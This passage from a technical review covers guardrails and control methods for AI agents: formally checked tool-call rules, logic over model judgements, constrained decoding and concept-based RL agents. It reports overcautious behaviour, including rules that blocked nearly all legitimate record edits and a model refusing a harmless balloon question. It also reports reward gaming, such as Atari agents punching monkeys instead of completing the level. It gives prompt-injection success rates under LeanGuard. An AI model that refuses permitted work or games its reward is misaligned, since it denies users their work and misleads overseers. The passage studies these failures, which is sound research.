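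They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules. These caught 87% of the risky programs and 96% of the robot's hazardous tasks, and kept the car within the law in five of the eight scenarios. Some rules were too broad and others too narrow. A rule meant to prevent unsafe pouring of liquids banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant. A rule for driving in fog or rain limited the car's speed only in the fast lane.

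Mondl and colleagues at the company Sondera automate the writing of rules more fully. Gemini 3 Pro drafts the rules in Cedar, a language Amazon developed for access permissions. An ordinary program checks the draft for errors and contradictions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges whether the draft matches the original text. Drafts that fail go back for revision. No language model takes part in enforcing the finished rules.

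Mondl and colleagues tried this on the 88 medical requirements from Hong and colleagues' study, 23 of which the Carnegie Mellon team had implemented. They then replayed that team's recorded runs. The new rules would have blocked at least one action in 167 of the 300 ordinary runs that had passed the handwritten guardrails. Mondl and colleagues take this as a sign that their rules cover more of the policy, which is probably true.

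But the rules also blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record, although these were ordinary tasks with no attempt at misuse. The two rules triggered most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before any change. A live agent might have complied after being blocked once, but a replay cannot show that. The study also did not measure completed tasks, so its results do not rule out that the rules would stop almost all useful work.

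Translating policies into rules has become very cheap. In *ActPlane* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.5 translated 607 policies for programming agents at about three cents each, compared with an estimated $11 for a software engineer. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, a model wrote 16 rules for the τ²-bench airline in one attempt, and they passed 32 of 33 handwritten tests.

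Finding the remaining mistakes in the translated rules takes the most work. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a model may omit a clause, misstate a condition or add a rule that the policy does not contain, and that the translation carries no formal guarantee. For *Soteria* (2026), researchers spent a few hours on each benchmark's policy, mostly reading it and checking the generated rules, and a later audit still found wrong or missing rules. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an in-car agent for which a model translates the policy at the start of each conversation, leaving little opportunity to review the result.

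### A checker with a proof

LeanGuard reduces a different risk, that the program which applies the rules has a bug. Its policies are in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions. The program allows a tool call if and only if

- at least one permit covers the call,
- the call meets every requirement that applies to it,
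- no prohibition applies, and
- the program can evaluate all of these without an error.

Because of the last condition, the program refuses when data is missing. Requirements can also refer to earlier events. For example, before the agent cancels a reservation, it must have looked up that reservation, and the customer must have confirmed that exact cancellation. The program takes these facts from the database and its own log, so a statement in the conversation that the customer has agreed does not count.

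Sankar and colleagues proved that the program allows a call only when the policy, as formally defined, permits it. This rules out most mismatches between the mathematics and the running code. But a language model drafted the 45 rules and people corrected them, and the proof would not reveal a mistake in them that both had missed.

The team ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 τ²-bench tasks in retail, airlines and telecoms. Without LeanGuard, at least 33 forbidden calls took effect, in 2% of runs. With it, none did, which its design again guarantees. The 2% is far below Hong and colleagues' 20% to 52%, probably in large part because the teams counted different things. Hong and colleagues counted every call that a guardrail would have blocked, whereas Sankar and colleagues counted only calls that changed something and could not check afterwards whether the customer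 had consented.

| Tasks completed | No guardrail | LeanGuard, bare refusal | LeanGuard, refusal with reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Telecoms | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

When the agent was told only that its call had not run, it completed significantly fewer tasks than without a guardrail (p = 0.007). When it was also told which rule it had broken and given a hint, the drop was no longer significant (p = 0.21). This fits Hong and colleagues' idea that error messages help agents recover, although the difference between the two kinds of refusal could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The overall drop comes from the retail tasks. One retail rule is stricter than the shop's written policy and stopped 158 calls, which may explain part of the drop.

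To get a measure that did not depend on LeanGuard's own rules, the team had a language model check each run for breaches of the written policy. It flagged 9.7% of runs without LeanGuard and 6.5% with LeanGuard and reasons (p = 0.002). The model made mistakes, such as flagging 18 activations of phone roaming because it did not have the record showing that the customer was abroad. Other flags concerned requirements that the Lean rules did not cover, such as when to transfer a customer to a human.

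LeanGuard also shows how much a guardrail's usefulness depends on what agents are permitted to do. On DTap, a test of prompt injection (text that tries to make an agent follow an attacker's instructions), it cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents were allowed only to read records, and their success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Telecoms was the exception, because legitimate tasks there rarely involve changing anything. The success rate on those tasks stayed at 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

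Some refused calls need only a small correction. If an agent tries to refund an order to the wrong card, for example, changing the card is enough to make the call permitted. Sankar and colleagues wrote a search that looks for a corrected call and proves that the policy allows it. It found one for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong value, usually within a few milliseconds. They ran the search only on recorded refusals, so nobody yet knows whether it would help agents complete more tasks.

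### Logic over a model's judgements

Most of the requirements that resisted code concern what an agent tells people, and no database records whether a reply is harmful. PL-Guard is designed for judgements of this kind, and its tests involve written replies instead of tool calls. A language model drafts a reply and then rates a list of statements about the exchange, such as "the response refuses the request". For each statement, the program reads off the probabilities q that the model gives to the answers "True" and "False", and rescales them:

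p = q(True) / (q(True) + q(False))

A program in the logic language ProbLog then combines these values according to written rules. For example, the model at first refused to answer the question "How do I blow up a balloon?" It estimated a probability of 0.867 that the reply was a refusal and 0.621 that the context was harmless. Under the rules, an unnecessary refusal requires both, so its probability is 0.867 × 0.621, or about 0.54. This exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so the model had to write a helpful answer.

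Chatterji and colleagues tested this on XSTest, which has 250 safe requests, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. All the methods used the same model, Phi-3, and a different language model graded the results.

| Method | Unsafe requests that got harmful help | Safe requests refused or needlessly limited |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
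| Language model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

PL-Guard let through one harmful reply and mishandled 36 safe requests, while the judge let through 12 harmful replies and mishandled 13 safe requests. Which is better depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal. Expanding the rules from 4 statements to 16 reduced both kinds of error, but expanding them to 24 changed nothing.

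The one harmful reply concerned a request for another person's official record. The model rated the request as harmful with a probability of only 0.060 and the reply with 0.107, so the rules put the risk at 0.006. The logic was correct for the numbers it received. Chatterji and colleagues could see from these numbers that the policy needed a statement about whether the user had authorisation. (They add that the reply, which directed the user to a government office, was arguably safe.)

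### How well learned guards follow written rules

The obvious alternative is to give a language model the whole policy and ask it which rules a conversation breaks. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how well this works. It pairs each of 1,000 conversations with three policies. The easiest policies average 16 rules, and each rule applies independently of the others. The middle level adds exceptions and conditions, and the hardest level rewrites the policy in invented terms that the model has to learn from the text. An answer counts as exact only if it lists all the broken rules and no others.

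| Model and method | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | In invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

GPT-5.5 had the best average of the ten general models tested. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-Safeguard to apply whatever policy it is given. The scores understate how well the models judge individual rules, because one mistake among many rules makes the whole answer wrong. If mistakes were independent, an exact score of 54% on 16 rules would mean that the model judged each rule correctly about 96% of the time. Language models wrote the conversations and policies and voted on the correct answers. Experts who checked a sample agreed with over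 90% of those answers, so some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key.

Exceptions caused many of the mistakes at the middle level. Models often applied an exception because a phrase in the conversation resembled its wording, even though the context showed that it did not apply. The specialised model improved from 2.0% to 42.3% when software presented one rule at a time, together with the relevant parts of the policy. That supports PL-Guard's approach of having the model make small judgements and a program combine them.

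Training a guard on a particular policy also helps. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained one to judge tool calls, using examples run in a test environment to see which broke the rules. Attacks succeeded 40% to 44% less often than against an agent that had the policy only in its prompt, though more than half of the attacks that worked against that agent still succeeded. The guard also rejected fewer legitimate requests.

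## Experiments on steering text and correcting models

A guardrail can stop an agent from cancelling the wrong ticket, but it cannot make the agent do a job the way its operator wants. Controllability has two parts, which need different tests. Operators may want to set a requirement in advance, for example that a product description mentions the price and stays under 30 words. They may also want to correct a fault in a trained model without changing anything else. Most experiments on requirements set in advance involve text generation, while the clearest example of a correction involves the video game Pong.

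### Keeping track of a required phrase

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program picks one, often at random in proportion to these probabilities. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities before the program picks, to make the text follow a rule. The simplest form, masking, sets a token's probability to zero if choosing it would make the rule impossible to satisfy, and rescales the rest.

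The program therefore has to know how much of the rule the text has already satisfied. For many rules a finite automaton can keep track of this, much as in a shield, by changing state as it reads each word. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, use the example of a text that must contain the phrase "gets cold". Its automaton needs three states:

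- A: the phrase has not appeared, and the last word was not "gets".
- B: the phrase has not appeared, but the last word was "gets".
- C: the phrase has appeared.

The automaton starts in A, and the word "gets" moves it to B. From B, "cold" moves it to C, another "gets" leaves it in B, and any other word sends it back to A. Once it reaches C it stays there, so a text satisfies the rule exactly when the automaton finishes in C. Standard algorithms can combine automata, for instance to require two phrases and a length of 20 to 25 words.

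### Why deleting forbidden words is not enough

When a sentence must end with "in the park", almost any opening could still lead to those words. Masking therefore changes nothing until the sentence has nearly reached its maximum length, and then it forces the phrase in. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with guidance, a popular masking tool, the text broke off after "an heavily secured" and continued with "in the park". Their own method, Ctrl-G, wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

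Ctrl-G prepares for the ending from the first word. It picks each token with a probability proportional to a product:

p(next | text so far, rule) ∝ p_LM(next | text so far) × p_HMM(rule will be met | text so far, next)

Ctrl-G multiplies the language model's ordinary probability for each token by an estimate of the chance that the finished text will satisfy the rule if that token is picked. Suppose the text must end "in the park" and so far reads "A man and a woman are". The language model gives "married" a probability of 0.3 and "walking" 0.1. If the chance of ending "in the park" is 0.001 after "married" and 0.02 after "walking", the products are 0.0003 and 0.002. Ctrl-G is then almost seven times as likely to write "walking" as "married", whereas masking would leave both of the model's probabilities unchanged.

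Computing the second factor exactly is infeasible because it requires adding up the probabilities of every continuation that satisfies the rule, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Ctrl-G therefore estimates it with a hidden Markov model (the HMM in the formula), a much simpler model of text in which each token depends only on a hidden state that changes from one position to the next. The researchers train the HMM on text sampled from the language model. Working backwards from the end of the text, an algorithm then calculates the probability of finishing with the rule satisfied for every pair of hidden state and automaton state. Shields use a similar backward calculation to find the lowest achievable risk.

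A poor estimate can make the text less natural, but it does not break the rule, because any token that would make the rule impossible to satisfy gets a factor of zero. The same hidden Markov model works without further training for any new rule that an automaton can express.

### Ctrl-G against GPT-4

Zhang and colleagues first tested Ctrl-G on CommonGen, a benchmark that asks for a natural sentence containing three to five given words in any grammatical form. With GPT-2 Large as the language model, every sentence contained all the words. Three earlier methods that don't guarantee this scored between 47.0% and 98.8%. GeLaTo, an earlier method that does guarantee it, also reached 100%, but Ctrl-G's sentences were closer to those people had written.

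They then compared Ctrl-G with GPT-4, at the time one of the strongest models available. Ctrl-G used a language model with 7 billion parameters and a hidden Markov model with about 2 billion. For each of 800 story passages, both systems had to continue the story or fill a gap in it. Some tasks also required certain phrases, a certain number of words, or both. Three people recruited online rated the texts for each passage from 1 to 5 without knowing about the constraints. A separate check established whether each text met them.

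| Task and system | Average quality | Constraint met | Constraint met and quality above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing, GPT-4 | 4.40 | 57% | 56% |
| Continuing, Ctrl-G | 4.08 | 100% | 92% |
| Filling a gap, GPT-4 | 3.44 | 36% | 24% |
| Filling a gap, Ctrl-G | 3.67 | 100% | 79% |

Ctrl-G's 100% compliance follows from its method, but the quality ratings show that it did not comply by writing gibberish. GPT-4 wrote better continuations. When filling a gap without constraints, the two systems were rated almost the same (3.79 and 3.77), but with both kinds of constraint GPT-4's rating fell to 3.10 and Ctrl-G's only to 3.59.

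The comparison does not include GPT-4 with a simple filter for the constraint. Each system produced 128 versions of every text, and the researchers kept the most probable one. Before choosing, they could have used a short program to count the words, search for the phrases and discard the GPT-4 versions that broke the constraint. With 128 versions, this would probably have left a compliant one in many cases.

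A small test on school mathematics shows that a model can satisfy a constraint and still get the answer wrong. In 293 of 1,319 problems, the 7-billion-parameter model failed to use all the numbers in the question. When Ctrl-G forced it to mention them all, accuracy on those problems rose by 3.4 percentage points, but only to 28.3%.

### Later versions

An ordinary hidden Markov model's predictions depend little on what a text is about. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "they fired the coach after just one", where replacing "coach" with "employee" barely changed the model's predictions for the next word. The paper's method, LTLA, sets the probabilities of the hidden states using the language model's internal representation of the text, which makes "season" and "game" more likely when the person fired is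 a coach. LTLA satisfied every constraint on CommonGen but made generation 14% slower.

Finite automata cannot keep track of unlimited nesting because they have a fixed number of states. This matters for database queries and program code, which consist largely of nested brackets. Scribner, Vergari and Belle (2026), in *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models*, extend the approach to automata with a stack, a list that stores each opening bracket until the matching one appears. Converting a nesting rule into an ordinary automaton of limited depth takes exponentially more memory as the nesting gets deeper, while their algorithm runs in polynomial time.

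They also show that better models still need constraints. They asked four open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, for a short, correctly nested sequence of square and angle brackets, and the models consistently failed. The models did better with the more familiar pair of round and square brackets.

### How masking distorts a model's preferences

Even when masking produces sensible text, it can change how common each valid output is. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with strings of five binary digits. The grammar, a set of rules that defines the valid strings, allows 00000 and any string that starts with 1, for a total of 17. Without the grammar, the model gives each of the 32 possible strings a probability of 1/32.

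If a program drew whole strings and threw away the invalid ones, each valid string would come up 1/17 of the time, or about 6%. With masking, the first digit is 0 half the time, and after that the grammar allows only zeros, so 00000 comes up in half of all outputs. Each of the other 16 strings keeps a probability of 1/32, or about 3%. Masking causes this distortion because it rescales the probabilities after every digit. The Semantic Probabilistic Layers of Ahmed and colleagues avoid it by rescaling once, over complete outputs.

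Grammar-aligned decoding is meant to restore the correct proportions. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains that this correction requires the probability that a continuation of the text so far will be valid, which is also the second factor in Ctrl-G. The 2024 method ASAp starts by overestimating this probability and lowers the estimate each time a sample runs into an invalid beginning. This takes many samples, and Özgü and colleagues found ASAp up to 20 times slower than masking.

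Their alternative, SHIM, trains a small model to predict the correction from information the masking software already keeps about its position in the grammar. On average, its best versions came four to five times closer to the correct proportions than masking, and about ten times closer than ASAp. They took at most 25% longer than masking.

These measure faithfulness to the language model, which is a benefit only if the model's preferences were already good. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead changes those preferences by training the model to work well under a given grammar, and the quality of its constrained output rose by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks.

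### Do forced formats harm reasoning?

Engineers use constrained decoding mostly to enforce formats such as JSON, which stores data in named fields for other software to read. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) warned that imposing a format can make a model's answers less accurate. When they told models to answer school mathematics problems in a set JSON layout, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 76% to 49% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 87% to 23%. Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89%.

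Those drops are weak evidence about constrained decoding, because the models received only an instruction and no mask. Software could not parse 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers to the mathematics problems, which probably accounts for much of its drop. A mask would have prevented those parsing failures.

Tam and colleagues also tested JSON mode, in which the provider enforces valid JSON. GPT-3.5 Turbo did especially badly with it on the task of giving the last letters of several words. It put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every response, so it answered before reasoning. On classification tasks, JSON mode often matched or beat free text. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, improved considerably at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases.

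Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) proved in *CRANE* that a grammar can limit which problems a model can solve by leaving it no room to reason. If the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer in a single step. Because its number of layers is fixed, it can carry out only a limited kind of parallel computation in that step. Unless two complexity classes that most experts consider different are equal, it then cannot solve some problems, such as deciding whether a route leads from one point to another in an arbitrarily large network of one-way streets. The same model can solve such problems if it may write out intermediate steps.

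The remedy is to let the grammar accept free text followed by a formatted answer. CRANE alternates between free text and constrained output, and gained up to 10 percentage points on symbolic reasoning benchmarks. The proof covers answering without intermediate steps, so it would apply equally to an unconstrained model told to reply with one word.

To find out how much of the loss comes from the request for a format and how much from the mask, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, varied the two separately. They used competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, with four formats. The averages for six open models were:

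| Condition | Output in valid format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No format requested | – | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

The request lowered accuracy by about four points, and the mask lowered it by less than two more. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second step recovered most of the loss. The two-step method improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two.

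Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, scored almost as well when asked for a format, and some of them improved on the logic puzzles. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points in mathematics when the software enforced XML, another data format. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained it only for enforced JSON. Its predecessor did not have this problem, so a constraint that is harmless for one model may sharply lower the next model's scores.

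Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and prove that masking cannot hurt under certain conditions. At each step, let Z be the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens. Masking divides the probability of the correct answer by the product of these values along its path:

p_masked(correct answer) = p(correct answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₜ)

No Z exceeds 1, so the probability of the correct answer rises or stays the same. Masking can still distort the proportions between answers, as in the example of the binary digits. If the correct answer there were 10110, masking would leave its probability at 1/32, whereas the correct proportions would make it 1/17.

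The proof assumes that the grammar allows the correct answer and that the model has already written its reasoning, so it does not cover formats imposed on the reasoning. It also treats a right answer in the wrong format as wrong, which is fair if a program has to read the answer but favours masking if a person will read it.

In experiments with eleven open models, masking matched or beat unmasked output when the prompt and the expected format were the same. Rules about what an answer can be, such as "exactly four letters" for the last letters of four names, brought larger and more consistent gains. With format and content rules together, Qwen3.5-9B improved from 86.8% to 89.9% on this task when a second model extracted its answers. The experiments tested such rules mainly on the letter task, where the length of the answer is known in advance. Constraints on the reasoning were less reliable.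 Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped in mathematics, but it lowered one model's score on competition problems by 6.6%.

These studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. A format does harm when it leaves no room for reasoning or makes the model answer before reasoning, and asking for the format can distract weaker models. Enforcing it only on the final answer, after the model has reasoned freely, usually does little harm and may help.

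### Tone and harmfulness

An automaton can require a phrase or ban a list of words, but nobody can list every rude or dangerous sequence of words. A threat may contain no offensive word, and a news report may quote an insult to condemn it. In *TRACE Back from the Future*, Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) point out that style, safety and persona depend on the meaning of the whole text and have no simple logical definition.

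Their method, TRACE, keeps the hidden Markov model of Ctrl-G but replaces the automaton with a classifier. The classifier gives every token a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights:

p(harmless | text) = w(x₁) × w(x₂) × … × w(xₙ)

If a text has one token with weight 0.5 and another with 0.8, and all the others have weight 1, its score is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The researchers fit the weights to an existing classifier's scores for sample texts. The hidden Markov model then gives the expected score over all continuations, which replaces the second factor in Ctrl-G's formula.

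This form makes the calculation fast, but the weights ignore context, so "shoot" has the same weight in a threat as in advice on photography. Weng and colleagues confirm that such classifiers are clearly worse than neural ones at judging toxicity. TRACE still did well in their main test, in which GPT-2 Large wrote 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts. An automatic scorer rated the toxicity of each continuation. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, and a lower value usually means more fluent writing. Diversity is based on the number of different word pairs.

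| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 25.4% | 25.6 | 0.87 |
| Retrained on preferences (DPO) | 2.6% | 21.6 | 0.76 |
| TRACE | 2.6% | 27.5 | 0.87 |
| TRACE, stronger setting | 1.6% | 29.8 | 0.85 |

TRACE reduced toxicity as much as retraining the whole model, without making the text more repetitive. It needs about ten seconds of training for a new attribute and makes generation about 10% slower. An operator can adjust the strength of the steering with a single number, and a stronger setting reduces toxicity further but makes the text less fluent. Yidou-Weng and colleagues report that LTLA reduced toxicity from 25.4% to 1.5%, barely lower than TRACE's 1.6%.

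None of these figures is zero. TRACE makes toxic text less likely but doesn't rule it out, so it resembles a training penalty more than a constraint layer, although it acts during generation.

Weng and colleagues also used TRACE to imitate 76 characters, with about 300 sample answers and three seconds of training for each. For the vast majority of the characters, an automatic classifier rated TRACE's output as more in character than the output from simple instructions. In one example, the model playing Thor had picked up the vocabulary of Thor's world but was not speaking as Thor. When asked how to define freedom, it started to talk about Loki, Odin and a "mighty Norse god".

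### An agent that watched the wrong paddle

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball past the opponent. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) that agents can play the game well without relying on the ball.

In their agents, called SCoBots, a program lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and size. Hand-written functions turn these into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to use these named values to choose actions, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree, a series of comparisons that a person can follow. They trained SCoBots and ordinary deep networks, which receive only the screen images, on nine Atari games, with three training runs for each type.

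In Pong, the deep networks averaged 16.4 and the SCoBots 17.2, both above the human reference score of 14.6. Random play scores −20.7. But the decision tree showed that a SCoBot chose its moves from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a short delay, so their heights are almost perfectly correlated (0.996). The paddle is also a more dependable signal than the ball, which flickers on the screen.

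Delfosse and colleagues tested this explanation by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both the SCoBots and the deep networks dropped to the level of random play, so the deep networks had learned a similar shortcut. The standard tool for inspecting them, which highlights the parts of an image that influence a decision, had not revealed this. It had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible.

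The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects. SCoBots trained without it could play both versions of the game. Their average score in the ordinary version hardly changed, from 17.2 to 17.5, so nobody could have detected the fault or the repair from that version alone.

This is better evidence of control than the retrained zebra classifier described earlier, because the opponent's position could no longer affect the agent at all, whereas a penalty only encouraged the classifier to follow its new rule. A test under changed conditions also confirmed that the agent's behaviour had improved. However, the named concepts may have mattered more for finding the fault than for repairing it. Once the researchers knew about the shortcut, they could also have painted over the opponent's paddle in the images and retrained a deep network, but they did not report trying this.

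### When guidance helps less

The researchers guided agents in the other games too, by removing concepts that seemed irrelevant and in some cases by adding rewards based on concepts. The results varied:

| Game | Deep network | SCoBot without guidance | SCoBot with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |
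| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 |

In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top and rescue a young kangaroo, but agents collected more points by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. An extra reward for moving towards the young kangaroo made them complete the level. This kind of guidance made no difference in Asterix, and guided agents scored well below unguided ones in Boxing. The study does not isolate the reason for the drop.

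A correction written in clear concepts can still fail. In the game Skiing, the skier has to pass between pairs of flags. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the skier's distance from the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. It skied down the slope only after they added a reward for speed. Both concepts meant exactly what their names said, but the first reward was badly specified, and the researchers found the mistake only by watching the agent.

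The researchers also tested the concepts under unusually favourable conditions, because the program read the objects from the game's memory, which is almost free of errors. In a further test, the program missed 5% of objects and shifted the rest by a few pixels. Neural versions of the agents coped with these errors in every game except Kangaroo. A list of objects and distances does not describe the maze that the agent has to find its way through in Ms. Pac-Man, and an operator cannot remove or reward something for which nobody has written a concept. The researchers chose all the corrections and simulated the expert feedback, so the study does not show whether other people would find the same faults or repair them correctly.

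### Overwriting a single concept

SCoBots build on concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts from an input and compute the answer from those concepts. A person can correct a single decision by overwriting a concept, without retraining the model. In the earlier example, the car drove on at a green light because the network had missed a pedestrian. If a safety driver sees the person crossing and sets "pedestrian" to 1, "stop" rises from 0.28 to 1 and the car brakes.

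This works only if the driver corrects every wrong value. Suppose the network's "red light" value also responds to pedestrians, as in a reasoning shortcut. At a green light with a person crossing, the network might give "red light" 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.1. "Stop" then gets 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91, so the car stops, but the stated reason is wrong. If the driver looks only at the traffic light and correctly sets "red light" to 0, "stop" falls to 0.1 and the car drives at the pedestrian.

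## Tests of whether symbols mean what their names say

In the last example, the car drove at a pedestrian even though the safety driver was right about the traffic light, because the network's "red light" value also responded to people. Researchers call the link between a symbol and the thing it names symbol grounding, and rules do little to ensure it. Developers usually train neurosymbolic models only on the right answers, such as "stop" or "go", because paying people to mark every pedestrian and traffic light in thousands of images is expensive. A model can then learn any meaning of "pedestrian" that leads to the right answers.

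### A car that stops for the wrong reason

Suppose a network reports a red light whenever the camera shows a red light or a pedestrian, and never reports a pedestrian. In an ordinary car it makes no mistakes, since the rule is to stop for either. The table compares this with the earlier case of an emergency vehicle, here an ambulance, which may cross red lights but must stop for people:

| In front of the car | Network reports | Ordinary car | Ambulance in an emergency |
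|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | nothing | goes (right) | goes (right) |
| Red light | red light | stops (right) | goes (right) |
| Pedestrian | red light | stops (right) | goes (wrong) |
| Pedestrian and red light | red light | stops (right) | goes (wrong) |

Both vehicles use the same network, and no road test of the ordinary car would have exposed the fault. The only visible sign is the false reason on the car's display, so the same fault reduces both safety and interpretability.

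It also undermines formal checks. An engineer can prove that the car stops whenever "pedestrian" is true, because this network never makes "pedestrian" true. The proof is correct, but the car may still fail to stop for real pedestrians, because the symbol doesn't mean what its authors intended.

If a car only has to choose the right action on roads like those in its training data, a network that has learned a shortcut does as well as a correct one and follows the rules as reliably. The shortcut becomes a problem when someone reuses the network's concepts under a new rule or relies on them as an explanation.

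### Sixty ways to read four digits

In a standard arithmetic test, a network reads two handwritten digits, and the training data give only their sum. Suppose a tiny training set contains only images of a 4 and a 5, which sum to 9, and images of a 3 and a 2, which sum to 5. The network could get both sums right by reading the digits correctly, but it could also do so by reading the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

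Ten ordered pairs of digits sum to 9 (0 + 9, 1 + 8 and so on), and six sum to 5, so 10 × 6 = 60 readings fit the data. Only one of them is intended. Adding more pictures of the same two pairs would not reduce that number of readings.

Adding different pairs of digits helps immediately. Marconato and colleagues add two sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8. If the network reads each image separately, it gives both 5s the same reading, which must be 5 for the total to be 10. It must then also read the 2, 3 and 4 correctly.

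Asking more questions about the original pairs also rules out some readings. If the data also state whether the first digit is larger than the second, 5 × 3 = 15 readings remain. If they state the product instead of the comparison, four remain, because 4 × 5 = 5 × 4 and the network can still swap the 4 with the 5, or the 3 with the 2. Marconato and colleagues write that the product leaves only the intended reading, which is a slip. Leaving only that reading requires the sum, the product and the comparison together.

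### Why accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut

The same kind of count works for the car. A scene contains a pedestrian, a red light, both or neither. The network has to read "neither" correctly, because that is the only combination where the rule allows "go". The other three combinations all mean "stop", so the network can read each of them as any of the three. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 readings, of which 26 are shortcuts. All 27 lead to the same action in every scene, so they have the same training loss and test accuracy, and nothing in training favours the correct one.

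Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, give the general formula for a network that can learn any reading and has seen every combination of concepts:

N = ∏ nᵧ^nᵧ

The product runs over the possible answers y, and nᵧ is the number of combinations that lead to y. For the car, N = 1¹ × 3³ = 27. N is 1 only if every answer follows from a single combination, which is rare in practice. For the parity of three binary digits (whether an odd number of them are 1), each answer follows from four combinations, so N = 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536.

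The formula counts only readings that treat all scenes of one kind alike. A network can also blend readings, for example by splitting its probability between "pedestrian" and "red light", so there are infinitely many faulty networks. But *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* proves that, for probabilistic methods and under similar assumptions, every blend is a mixture of the counted readings. Eliminating the unblended shortcuts therefore eliminates the blends too.

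### What makes shortcuts disappear

The same paper traces shortcuts to the rules, the data, the loss and the network. All four affect a more general count:

N = Σ_α [β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data]

Here g is the true combination of concepts in a scene, α is a reading that turns it into the combination the network outputs, and β is the rule that turns a combination into an answer. The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the sum is over every reading the network can learn.

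Symmetry in the rules creates shortcuts. "Pedestrian or red light" has the same truth value if the two concepts trade places, so the answers can't be used to distinguish them. If the answer were a total that counts 1 for a pedestrian and 2 for a red light, each total from 0 to 3 would come from only one combination, and there would be no shortcuts.

The data matter because each new combination adds a condition that a reading has to meet, as 5 + 5 = 10 did. Developers can also add a condition to the loss, such as requiring that a second network can redraw the image from the reported concepts.

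The network's design limits which readings are possible. A network that looks at two digits at once can report them in the wrong order and still get the sum right. Reading each digit separately with the same weights prevents this. The number of digits can also matter. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets the parity of two binary digits right, but it gets the parity of three wrong.

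Wang, Tsamoura and Roth proved a more general result in 2023 for networks that read items separately. If a rule gives a different answer for each value when all the items have the same value, reducing the error on answers eventually reduces the error on concepts as well. Sums meet this condition, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on all give different totals. The parity of two digits does not, because 0 and 0 give the same parity as 1 and 1. Items are harder to separate in a street scene than in a set of digits, because a developer would first have to draw a box around every object or use an object detector that makes mistakes of its own.

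### Checking the rules before training

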